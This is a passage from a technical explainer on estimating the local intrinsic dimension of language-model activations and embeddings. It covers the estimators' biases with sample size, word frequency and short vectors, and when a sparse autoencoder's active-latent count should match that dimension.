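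A single ratio also gives an estimate, $1/\log(r_2/r_1)$, which is the maximum-likelihood formula with $k = 2$. For the distances 5 and 7, the estimate is 3.0. If the second neighbour were at 5.05 instead, it would be about 100. Whatever the true dimension, roughly one token in ten would get an estimate more than ten times too high, and one in a hundred would get an estimate more than a hundred times too high. Large errors become rarer only in proportion to their size, so the estimate has no finite mean. It can also exceed the number of coordinates, because, as Binnie and colleagues note, estimators based on distances can exceed the dimension of the whole space. A single ratio is therefore useless for measuring the dimension at one token.

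*Less is More* makes TwoNN local by pooling many ratios for each token. It removes duplicate vectors, finds a token's 64 or 128 nearest neighbours, and fits TwoNN to that small set. This steadies the estimate but can distort it, because a point at the edge of the set may have its true nearest neighbours outside. Binnie and colleagues call this error clipping bias. They describe a method, TLE, that also uses the distances among the neighbours but adjusts them to avoid this bias. TLE assumes that the dimension changes smoothly from point to point, which would fail where pieces of different dimensions meet.

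GRIDE, by Denti and colleagues (2022), compares neighbours that are farther away. For two chosen neighbours, the $n_1$th and the $n_2$th, it computes $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, give the probability density of this ratio:

$$p(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}}$$

The beta function $B$ is there only to make the total probability equal to 1. When $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$, the density becomes $d/\mu^{d+1}$, the Pareto distribution that TwoNN uses. For other pairs, a computer searches for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable.

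You can estimate the dimension roughly by hand when $n_2$ is twice $n_1$. In the example, the third neighbour is at distance 8 and the sixth at distance 10, so the count doubles while the radius grows by a quarter. The dimension is about $\log 2/\log 1.25$, or 3.1.

Using farther neighbours reduces the effect of measurement noise. Small random displacements of the points can change the nearest distances a lot, but they hardly affect the ratio of the 64th distance to the 32nd. Schulte and Rügamer computed six ratios for activations from three language models, from the second distance over the first to the 64th over the 32nd, doubling both neighbour numbers each time. Each ratio gives the dimension at a different scale.

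GRIDE usually combines one distance ratio from every point in a data set. For a single token, the ratio of the 64th nearest-neighbour distance to the 32nd would give a dimension estimate with a relative standard deviation of about 18%, compared with 13% for the maximum-likelihood estimate from all 64 distances.

### Expected Simplex Skewness

Expected Simplex Skewness, which Johnsson, Soneson and Fontes proposed in 2014, measures angles and volumes instead of the growth in the number of neighbours. A simplex is a triangle or its counterpart in higher dimensions. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle version as its main estimator. This version takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of an activation and draws an arrow from the neighbours' mean to each neighbour. Any two arrows span a triangle, and the statistic compares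 the areas of these triangles with the areas they would have if the arrows met at right angles.

On a line, all arrows point in the same or opposite directions, so the triangles have no area and the statistic is 0. If the arrows spread evenly in all directions, it is about 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.79 in three and 0.95 in ten, and it approaches 1 as the dimension rises. The estimator uses this theoretical curve to convert the measured statistic into a dimension. The curve flattens at high dimensions, rising by less than 0.001 between 100 and 110, so the statistic has to average over many triangles. This is feasible because 100 neighbours form 4,950 pairs. Domenichelli and colleagues use every pair when there are at most 5,000, and a random sample of 5,000 when there are more.

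They also leave the activation itself out of the cloud, using its distances to other activations only to choose the neighbours. This estimate can therefore differ from the maximum-likelihood estimate for the same token even when neither is noisy.

### Choosing k

A larger $k$ reduces the noise in the estimate but widens the neighbourhood, which makes it more likely to curve, vary in density or include data with a different dimension. Proofs that an estimator converges to the true dimension typically require $k$ to grow without limit while $k/N$ shrinks to zero, so that each neighbourhood holds many points but remains tiny compared with the whole dataset. With a fixed reference set, increasing $k$ also increases $k/N$.

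Levina and Bickel tested the effect of $k$ on data from a five-dimensional normal distribution. The estimates were far too high for the smallest values of $k$, close to 5 by about $k = 10$, and somewhat too low for large $k$. The shortfall was smaller with more data and larger in higher dimensions. They chose to average the estimates over all $k$ from 10 to 20, which suits their aim of estimating one dimension for a whole data set. For a single token, averaging over that range leaves most of the noise. Binnie and colleagues also expected the error to grow with $k$, but in their tests it did not always grow.

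Sometimes no choice of $k$ is correct, because the dimension depends on the scale. A line with a little noise added looks one-dimensional from afar but has more dimensions close up. In another simulation, Levina and Bickel drew points from a five-dimensional distribution so narrow that it was nearly a line. With 100 points, the estimated dimension was close to that of a line. With 2,000 points it was higher, because the points filled out the space around the line. Adding reference points at a fixed $k$ shrinks the neighbourhoods, so it can change the scale at which the dimension is measured as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

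The neighbourhood's radius grows in proportion to $k^{1/d}$, so a larger $k$ widens it less in higher dimensions. Going from 20 neighbours to 1,000 makes the radius 3.7 times as large in three dimensions, 1.5 times in ten and 1.08 times in fifty. In fifty dimensions, the neighbourhood is therefore almost as local with 1,000 neighbours as with 20, but only because the 20 nearest were already far away.

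Domenichelli and colleagues chose $k = 1{,}000$ nearest neighbours from a reference set of 15,000 activations, mainly because small neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates. Each neighbourhood therefore covers a fifteenth of the set. To check whether the set was large enough, they enlarged it from 12,000 to 15,000 activations. In a middle layer of the language model Pythia, this changed the median estimate by 0.03% for $k = 50$ and by 2.54% for $k = 1{,}000$. When they ranked the same texts using five independently drawn reference sets, the order was much the same. These checks show that the estimates are repeatable, but the researchers acknowledge that stable estimates may not be local.

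### High dimensions and sample size

The same calculation shows why estimates are usually too low in high dimensions. If $N = 15{,}000$ reference points are spread evenly through a ball centred on the token, the distance to the $k$th neighbour is about $(k/N)^{1/d}$ times the ball's radius.

| True dimension | Distance to the 100th neighbour, as a share of the ball's radius |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19% |
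| 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% |

In a fifty-dimensional ball, the "local" neighbourhood of a token at the centre reaches nine-tenths of the way to the edge. But 99.5% of the points in the ball lie in the outer tenth of its radius, so much of a typical token's neighbourhood falls outside the data. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than $r^d$, and the dimension estimate is too low.

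Levina and Bickel found similar underestimation for points on the surface of a sphere, which has no edge but curves away over long distances, so edges are not the only cause. Removing edge points from other data sets did not significantly reduce the bias. They rejected correcting the estimates with a calibration curve from simulated data, because the size of the bias depends on how the data are distributed as well as on the dimension.

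Schulte and Rügamer show that the maximum-likelihood method and TwoNN drastically underestimate dimension in the higher range relevant to modern neural networks. Domenichelli and colleagues tested their estimators on 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional normal distribution, and the maximum-likelihood estimates were well below 100. Expected Simplex Skewness, which uses angles, was also too low at very small $k$. An estimator can use angles to detect a high dimension without close neighbours if the data spread out in the same way at every scale, as they do in this test. Activations may not spread out this way, in which case the angles among distant neighbours describe a larger region than the surroundings of one token.

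More data helps, but the amount needed grows exponentially. The best-known limit comes from Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) and concerns the correlation dimension, a global figure based on how the number of pairs of points within distance $r$ grows with $r$. A set of $N$ points has about $N^2/2$ pairs. In $d$ dimensions, the share of pairs closer together than a fraction $\rho$ of the data's width is about $\rho^d$. For even one such pair to exist,

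$$\frac{N^2}{2}\rho^d \geq 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \geq \sqrt{2}\,\rho^{-d/2}$$

If the short distance is a tenth of the width, $N$ must be at least about $10^{d/2}$, so $N$ points can reveal at most about $2\log_{10}N$ dimensions, or 8 for 15,000 points. This minimum $N$ gives only about one pair of points within the short distance, which is far too few to measure a growth rate. Grillet and Souto (2022), in *Effective estimation of the dimension of a manifold from random samples*, therefore give the requirement as $10^{d/2}$ times a large but undetermined constant. Hong and Hong (1994), in *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, derive a stricter bound of the same form, $N > \sqrt{2}\,(\sqrt{27.5})^d$, which would limit 15,000 points to five dimensions.

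The limit for a single token is tighter, because only the $N$ distances from that token count and not all the pairs. Finding $k$ neighbours within a fraction $\rho$ of the data's radius requires

$$N\rho^d \geq k$$

With 15,000 reference points and $k = 100$, the nearest neighbours lie within a tenth of the data's radius only up to dimension 2, and within half of it up to dimension 7. A million reference points would raise these limits to 4 and 13. In higher dimensions, the estimator still returns a value, but it describes a region that spans much of the data.

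Grillet and Souto calculate how many points are needed to find the right dimension of a smooth, evenly sampled shape with a 90% success rate. Their method counts the pairs of points within each of two chosen distances and rounds the resulting dimension to a whole number. For a four-dimensional torus, which is a product of four circles, the proven guarantee requires 18,262 points, while a less strict calculation that agrees with their simulations requires 1,958. For a ten-dimensional torus, the corresponding numbers are about 4 billion and about 300 million.

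A correlation with the active count depends on how the tokens' estimated dimensions compare with one another, so the estimates don't need to be exact. Underestimation would leave the tokens in the same order if it depended only on the true dimension, but it also depends on the density and shape of each token's surroundings, so a token with a higher true dimension can receive a lower estimate.

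## What these estimates respond to in language-model activations

In most language models, estimates of the dimension of activations rise through the early layers, peak in the middle, and then fall or level off. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the rise to a middle peak in six models, using both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood method. Domenichelli and colleagues found it in three models with Expected Simplex Skewness. Researchers often interpret the peak as the stage at which a model forms abstract representations of the text. Schulte and Rügamer object that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates must be responding to something else.

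### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Their argument depends on neural networks computing Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that the outputs for any two inputs are at most $L$ times as far apart as the inputs. Multiplying by a matrix, applying ReLU and normalising an activation are all Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of these steps. Attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into a token's activation, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. For language models, the result therefore applies to bounded sets of activations.

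Suppose a layer turns the activation $x$ into $y$. Every activation within distance $\rho$ of $x$ then ends up within $L\rho$ of $y$, so the share of activations near $y$ is at least as large as the share near $x$:

$$\nu(B(y, L\rho)) \geq \mu(B(x, \rho))$$

Here $\mu(B(x,\rho))$ is the share of the layer's inputs within $\rho$ of $x$, and $\nu(B(y,L\rho))$ is the share of its outputs within $L\rho$ of $y$. The next step is to take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$, which is negative for small radii and so reverses the inequality:

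$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)} \leq \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho + \log L}$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ falls without limit and $\log L$ becomes negligible by comparison. The left side approaches the dimension at $y$ and the right side approaches the dimension at $x$, so the dimension at $y$ cannot be higher than the dimension at $x$. For example, a layer can stretch or fold a two-dimensional sheet, or flatten it into a line, but it cannot turn the sheet into a three-dimensional solid.

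The argument applies to each point separately, so it also holds for data made of pieces with different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even with a consistent bias, because the estimates rise where the true dimension must stay level or fall.

For language models, they also show that the true dimension is zero at every activation in every layer. The vocabulary and every text are finite, so all possible texts can be listed in a numbered sequence, and each text that can occur has some probability $c$ above zero. Any ball around that text's activation, however small, therefore contains at least a share $c$ of the data. The dimension is at most the limit of $\log c/\log r$ as the radius $r$ shrinks to zero, and that limit is zero.

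### What the argument leaves standing

If local intrinsic dimension means the limit at zero radius, the zero result implies that it is the same for all tokens, so it cannot correlate with the active count. Only dimension at a finite scale can differ from token to token.

The fact that texts are discrete hardly matters at a finite scale, just as a sheet of paper is two-dimensional for anyone writing on it even though it consists of separate atoms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, so any feasible reference set contains a tiny fraction of the possible activations. The distances between points in the reference set are therefore presumably far larger than the gaps between possible activations, which make the dimension zero in the small-scale limit.

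The Lipschitz argument does not rule out rising estimates at a finite scale either, because $\log L$ drops out only in the limit. Suppose points are spread over a strip 100 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide. An estimator that compares neighbours about 10 centimetres apart gives a dimension close to 1. If a layer widens the strip a hundredfold, which is a Lipschitz function with $L = 100$, the strip becomes a square and the estimate at the same distance rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 throughout, but the higher estimate correctly describes how the points now fill the space around one another. Schulte and Rügamer thus refute the claim that the estimates recover the true dimension, but not the use of an estimate as a description at a stated scale.

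The theorem compares all of a layer's input with all of its output, but most researchers, including Schulte and Rügamer, measure only the activation at the last token, where the theorem doesn't rule out a rise in dimension. Suppose some texts all end in a full stop, after a word whose vector could vary smoothly along a line. Before the first layer, the full stops all have the same vector, so their dimension is zero. Once attention has brought in information about the preceding word, their activations can form a line, which has dimension one. The dimension at the last token can rise in this way even though every step is Lipschitz, because the variation was already there at another position. The case against a true dimension in language models therefore rests on the finite vocabulary rather than on the Lipschitz theorem.

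### Growing distances and spreading variance

To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer computed last-token activations for 10,000 Wikipedia texts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moves their ratio towards one and raises the estimate. For example, if the 32nd and 64th neighbours lie at distances 4 and 5, the estimated dimension is about 3.1. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 10.

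The number of coordinates cannot explain the rise in the estimates, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. Average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two activations point in the same direction, does not explain it either, because it barely changed across the layers. The lengths of the activations and the distances between them grew together, but length alone cannot explain the rise, because rescaling all the activations by the same factor leaves the estimates unchanged.

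Schulte and Rügamer then measured how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$th principal direction, the von Neumann entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39, when the variance is split equally among four directions, and 0.17 when one direction has 97% of it and the other three have 1% each. In the three language models and several image models, entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer propose reading the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance spreads, rather than as the dimension of a manifold.

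This evidence concerns whole layers. A layer has only one entropy value, computed from all its activations, so entropy cannot explain why two tokens in the same layer get different estimates.

### The number of copies of a word

Osman and colleagues found that estimates differ between tokens partly because the data contain more activations of some words than of others. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, 10,000 nouns from ordinary text had a higher estimated dimension than 10,000 prepositions in nearly every layer. This doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings, because the nouns included more than 2,600 different words and the prepositions only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 activations per word, the prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

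They then varied the number of different words directly. They took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun in the fourth sentence, and used that noun's activation. They built eleven data sets of $N = 10{,}000$ activations each, with the number of distinct nouns, $n$, ranging from 1 to 10,000. They applied GRIDE to activations from eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing the distance to the $k$th neighbour with the distance to the $(k/2)$th, for six values of $k$ from 16 to 512.

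If activations of the same noun lie closer to one another than to those of other nouns, simple counting predicts what the estimate measures. Each noun has $m = N/n$ activations, so each activation has $m - 1$ others of the same noun, and these are its nearest neighbours. As long as $k$ is below $m$, both distances lead to the same noun. The switch begins at

$$k = m = \frac{N}{n}$$

where the farther neighbour must belong to a different noun but the nearer one need not. It ends at $k = 2m$, where both belong to different nouns. The table shows the result for $k = 128$.

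| Distinct nouns | Activations per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 50 | 200 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 100 | 100 | Same noun | Different noun |
| 250 | 40 | Different noun | Different noun |

In what Osman and colleagues call the local regime, both neighbours come from the same noun, and the estimate describes how that noun's activation varies with context. In the global regime, both neighbours come from different nouns, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary spreads through the space.

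The estimates switched between the local and global regimes at the predicted point in all eight models, and also did so with the maximum-likelihood method. When plotted against $k/m$, the curves for all six values of $k$ nearly coincided, although the prediction has no adjustable parameters. Estimates were higher in the global regime. They rose with the number of activations per noun in the local regime, and with the number of nouns in the global regime before levelling off.

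The number of activations per word also helps to explain the reversal between nouns and prepositions at $k = 128$. In ordinary text, the nouns had about four activations each, which put them in the global regime. The prepositions averaged more than 200, so the common ones were in the local regime. With 400 activations per word, both groups were in the local regime.

The assumption behind the counting holds less well near the output. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's nearest $m - 1$ neighbours were activations of the same word, but the share fell to 20–40% in the last layers for data sets with many different nouns.

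That change can create a misleading pattern across layers. Suppose the 64th neighbour lies at distance 10. If the 128th is the same noun at distance 11, the dimension is about 7.3, but if it is a different noun at distance 20, the dimension is 1. For data sets at the switch from same-noun to different-noun neighbours, the estimates were low in early layers, where words form tight clusters, and high in the last ones, where the clusters mix. This produced a second peak near the output, which Osman and colleagues regard as an artefact. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes.

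A reference set drawn from ordinary text contains both regimes, so two tokens' estimates can measure different things even with the same formula and $k$. Suppose the set has 15,000 activations, 5% of them for the word "the". A new occurrence of "the" then has 750 copies in the set, and with $k = 100$ its estimate describes how "the" varies with context. If a noun has 10 copies, at least 90 of its 100 neighbours are other words, so its estimate mostly describes how those words spread around it. In general, if a token has $c < k$ copies in the set, at least a fraction $1 - c/k$ of its neighbours are other words.

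Word frequency alone could make the dimension estimates correlate with the active count. Rare words tend to fall in the global regime, where estimates are higher, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that rarer tokens activate more latents in their ReLU autoencoders. The estimate and the active count would then both be higher for rare words, even if context affected the activations of rare and common words in the same way.

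Domenichelli and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they cut every excerpt at a full stop and use the activation of the last token. Nearly all the points in their reference set are therefore full stops, and there are far more of these than their $k$ of 1,000. Their estimates describe how the preceding text changes the activation of a full stop. This makes the estimates comparable with one another, but they do not cover the words inside a sentence.

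### Changes during training

*Less is More* estimates the dimension at ordinary tokens in running text, so it can include tokens in both regimes. In most of its experiments, the measured tokens and their possible neighbours came from the same random sample of 60,000 last-layer activations. The paper mostly reports the average of the estimates.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues lowered that average by 1.19 standard deviations on other dialogues from the same collection, but by no more than about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit texts. The comparison used the same tokens before and after fine-tuning, so a change in the mix of words cannot explain the drop.

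In another experiment, a small model learned to add numbers modulo 197. With enough training examples, it first memorised them and only much later solved new sums, a delay called grokking. The average dimension on the training examples began to fall at about the time accuracy on new sums began to rise. When trained on only 10% or 15% of all possible sums, the model did not learn to solve new ones during the period studied, and the dimension rose and then stayed roughly level.

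In a model that classifies emotions, the average estimate fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after the first pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 as the model overfitted and its loss on new examples increased. In a model that tracks what a user wants in a dialogue, the average levelled off after roughly 25,000 batches, at about the same time as accuracy. The loss on new examples had reached its minimum much earlier, after 7,500 batches.

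These results suggest that the average reflects real changes in the activations, but they are weaker evidence about single tokens. In one set of dialogues, the middle half of the token estimates ranged from about 5.5 to 8. If each estimate used 128 independent ratios, sampling noise alone would spread the middle half over less than one dimension. Tokens therefore seem to differ, although word frequency could explain this. The values depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size, so the researchers treat them as relative and do not compare them between model architectures.

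### Short vectors near the origin

Differences in vector length can also distort the estimates. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) shows this for embedding tables, which hold one fixed vector for each token. The model looks up these vectors before it takes any context into account. Many of these tables contain a cluster of unusually short vectors.

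In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary vectors of length 1 are often almost at right angles, which puts them about 1.41 apart. A very short vector is only about 1 away from either, so an ordinary token's nearest neighbours are short vectors, all at nearly the same distance. If two short vectors have lengths 0.10 and 0.12 and are at right angles to an ordinary one, they are 1.0050 and 1.0072 away from it. The estimate from the single ratio of these distances is about 460, whatever the dimension of the other data.

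Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors from the embedding tables of eleven models. In eight of them, the maximum-likelihood estimate of intrinsic dimension fell by 41% to 90%, while removing a random tenth raised it slightly. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* had found that the dimension grew with model size in the Pythia models. Quemy reproduced this growth, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion, but after the shortest vectors were removed, all the estimates lay between about 10 and 17. In most of the tables tested, putting back a quarter of the removed vectors raised the estimate almost to its original value. Scaling all vectors to length one usually lowered the estimates about as much as removing the short ones.

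An average can hide this distortion. The estimate for GPT-2's whole table fell only from 15 to 13, but the median single-token estimate, computed with 20 neighbours, fell from 52 to 24, and the share of tokens with estimates above 300 fell from 22% to zero.

These measurements are of embedding tables, and whether activations show the same effect depends on the angles between them. Two vectors of length 1 are more than 1 apart only if their cosine similarity is below 0.5. A vector near the origin can therefore be an activation's nearest neighbour only if no other activation of similar length points in roughly the same direction. Schulte and Rügamer found average cosine similarities of around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, where a typical pair of activations is closer together than either is to the origin. In Llama and Mistral the average was around 0.2, so short vectors could distort the estimates there.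 Estimates for rare words would be more susceptible than those for common words, which have many similar activations nearby.

### Whether a neighbourhood has one dimension

The nearest-neighbour formulas assume that the data around a token have a single dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a given radius and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. On a manifold that does not curve too sharply, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension.

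They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the data can vary in more directions at short distances than at long ones. For example, the strip 100 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide has a slope of 2 at short distances and 1 at long ones. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

The slope does rise where pieces of different dimensions meet. If a line passes through a sheet, the number of points within radius $r$ of the meeting point grows, in suitable units, as $r + r^2$. The slope of the plot is then

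$$\frac{r + 2r^2}{r + r^2}$$

which is 1.09 at $r = 0.1$, 1.5 at $r = 1$ and 1.91 at $r = 10$. A nearest-neighbour estimate at this point could be anywhere between 1 and 2, depending on $k$.

Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of the other models. They rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Some of these tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either nouns or verbs.

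At a significance threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce 32 to 50 rejections per model without a correction for the number of tests. The researchers state that their p-values include this correction. Even if they do not, the smallest p-value in each model would pass the strictest correction at the 5% level. At least a few tokens therefore seem to lie at irregular points, although the test cannot distinguish points where regions of different dimension meet from points of very sharp curvature. There could be many more, because the test can fail to reject a token that lies at an irregular point.

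Robinson and colleagues also argue that the tables cannot be single manifolds because the estimated dimension varies so much between tokens. In GPT-2, a quarter of the short-distance estimates were below 20 and a quarter were above 531. Short vectors now appear to cause most of that spread. When Quemy reran the test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median short-distance estimate from 507 to 41. The number of tokens that failed the manifold test fell only from three to two.

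It is uncertain whether the irregular points carry over to activations. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that the test covers only the fixed vectors and that the irregularities may or may not persist once the model adds context. Robinson and colleagues prove that the irregularities generally persist in the model's output, taken over enough tokens, if the table's dimension is less than half the number of coordinates. GPT-2 fails this condition under their own short-distance estimate but would meet it under Quemy's lower one. The theorem does not cover the activation of a single token in a middle layer. In activations, Li and Sarwate found groups with different dimensions, but they had fixed the number of groups in advance.

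*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) replaces the single-manifold assumption with a weaker one, that a smooth manifold or a small union of manifolds approximates the data in each sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings. A neighbourhood on one manifold has a single dimension, but a union can have several, and the estimate then blends them in proportions that depend on $k$. This could happen at the edge of a word's cluster. If a word has 60 copies in the reference set and $k$ is 100, its neighbourhood must include other words, so it combines the variation of one word across contexts with the variation between words, which may differ in dimension.

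## When the active count and the local dimension should agree

The active count puts a ceiling on the local dimension under two conditions: the same latents are active on every activation near a given one, and the autoencoder reconstructs these activations exactly. Let $S$ be the shared support, containing $|S|$ latents. The decoder then builds every nearby reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i$$

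The constant $b_{dec}$ and the directions $d_i$ are fixed, so only the $|S|$ values $a_i$ can differ from one reconstruction to the next. The reconstructions therefore vary in at most $|S|$ directions. If each reconstruction equals its activation, the activations also vary in at most $|S|$ directions.

As in the restaurant review example, the active count equals the local dimension if the active latents' directions are linearly independent and their values vary independently. Linear independence ensures that different values give different reconstructions. If a third active latent's direction lay in the same plane as the other two, the count would be three but the dimension only two.

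The argument applies to one region of constant support at a time. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that these regions cover the whole activation space without overlapping, and that within each one a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK autoencoder is an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). According to *SplInterp* (2025), the rank of that function, the number of dimensions its output can fill, equals the active count. But the output fills that many dimensions only if the input varies enough. If the activations in a region lie along a single curve, their reconstructions do too, regardless of the rank.

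*SplInterp* also describes the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region. This autoencoder would fit each region with its own principal directions, and the number of directions would track the local intrinsic dimension. A sparse autoencoder is less flexible because it uses one dictionary for all regions. Lu and colleagues prove that, for a different design, the number of active units matches the dimension as the noise goes to zero.

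Finding the correct dictionary would not guarantee equality either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features. It calls the features rich if, for each set of K features, no finite number of subspaces of dimension less than K contains all the combinations of values that occur. It proves that no other dictionary can then reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents, and that a dictionary with fewer latents in total must allow at least 2K active ones. For example, let K = 2 and suppose that two features have the values $t$ and $t^2$, with $t$ between 1 and 2. Each line through the origin meets the curve $(t, t^2)$ at most once, so no finite number of lines covers it and the pair is rich. Each activation has two active latents, but the activations form a curve, so their local dimension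 is one.

### Features that are only on or off

Suppose all the activations near a token contain the feature "written in French" at the same strength, while the strength of a second feature, formality, varies. Two latents are active, but the activations form a line, so the local dimension is one. The active count is higher because it includes the constant feature.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* takes as its simplest case features that have a strength of 1 when present and 0 otherwise. If all features were like this, each set of active latents would correspond to a single activation, so the local dimension would be zero regardless of the set's size. The marker that opens each text is a real example, with 10 active latents.

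Most latents vary in strength when active, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that the range can be very wide. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders whose latents could only be zero or one. Reconstruction error rose, so the strengths carry information about the activations. But these findings cover all the tokens on which a latent fires. Among the nearest neighbours of one token, the strength of the "written in French" latent may hardly change, even if it varies widely across the training text.

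On-or-off features can still affect an estimate made over longer distances, where neighbours have different features active. Suppose there are 10 such features, with directions at right angles, and every combination is equally common. Ten combinations differ from a given one in a single feature and lie at distance 1. Another 45 differ in two features and lie at distance $\sqrt{2}$. Increasing the radius from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ therefore raises the number of neighbouring combinations from 10 to 55, which gives a dimension of $\log 5.5/\log\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.9. The result is the same at every activation, although the active count ranges from 0 to 10, because the estimate depends on how many features could change nearby, including those that are off.

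### Values that vary together

If a latent for legal language always has twice the value of a latent for formality, the two vary along a single line, so they add two to the active count but only one to the local dimension.

If the correlation is imperfect, the activations form a long, narrow cloud. For two latents with equally variable values, a correlation of 0.99 and directions at right angles, the cloud is about 14 times as long as it is wide. The estimate then depends on scale, as it does for the strip 100 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide. Two correlated latents therefore tend to add less than one each to a practical estimate, even though the dimension in the limit of small distances is two.

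An autoencoder can also introduce such correlations itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can exactly reconstruct activations that lie on a single line. Let $v$ be the line's direction, and choose two latent directions at 60° to it, on opposite sides:

$$d_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad d_- = \tfrac{1}{2}v - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u$$

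Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The parts along $u$ cancel, so $d_+ + d_- = v$, and the activation $3v$ equals $3d_+ + 3d_-$. Other angles also work, with different values. With a penalty on each active latent, a single latent along $v$ would give a lower loss. TopK has no such penalty, so when K is at least 2, one latent and two give the same loss.

### Circles and other curved features

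Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it takes up a plane. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down from the centre, can reconstruct a circle exactly. At an angle $t$ in the upper right quarter, the activation is

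$$x = \cos t\; d_{right} + \sin t\; d_{up}$$

Two latents are active everywhere except at the four points that lie exactly on a latent's direction. The count is therefore twice the dimension even though the reconstruction is perfect.

As Engels, Michaud and colleagues point out, a sparsity penalty discourages this solution. It can lead the autoencoder to learn many latents that cover the same plane. Suppose 12 latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one and only the closest one fires. If the activation lies at an angle $\delta$ from that latent, the best value for the latent is $\cos\delta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. Since $\delta$ is at most 15°, the squared error is at most 0.067.

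| Latents around the circle | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the exact solution has a loss of $2\lambda$, and 12 latents that fire one at a time have a loss of $\lambda$ plus an average error of 0.023. Firing one at a time gives a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.023. Researchers call this arrangement tiling because each latent covers its own stretch of the curve.

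Tiling makes the count equal to the dimension, but partly by coincidence. As the activation moves along the circle, the active latent's value stays between 0.97 and 1, and it is the same 10° to either side of the latent's direction. The reconstruction moves slightly towards and away from the centre while the activation moves around the centre, so almost all of the movement that gives the circle its one dimension ends up in the reconstruction error.

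*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports experiments with ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into progressively finer arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early.

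A likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires when an activation extends far enough in one direction, which depends on length as well as angle. A point on the latent's direction at distance 1 has a projection of 1, and a point 45° away at distance 2 has a projection of 1.41. If the first point activates the latent, the second does too, so the latent cannot be confined to a narrow arc. The varying radius also makes the shape a two-dimensional ring. Two active latents can represent it exactly, so here the count and the dimension would agree.

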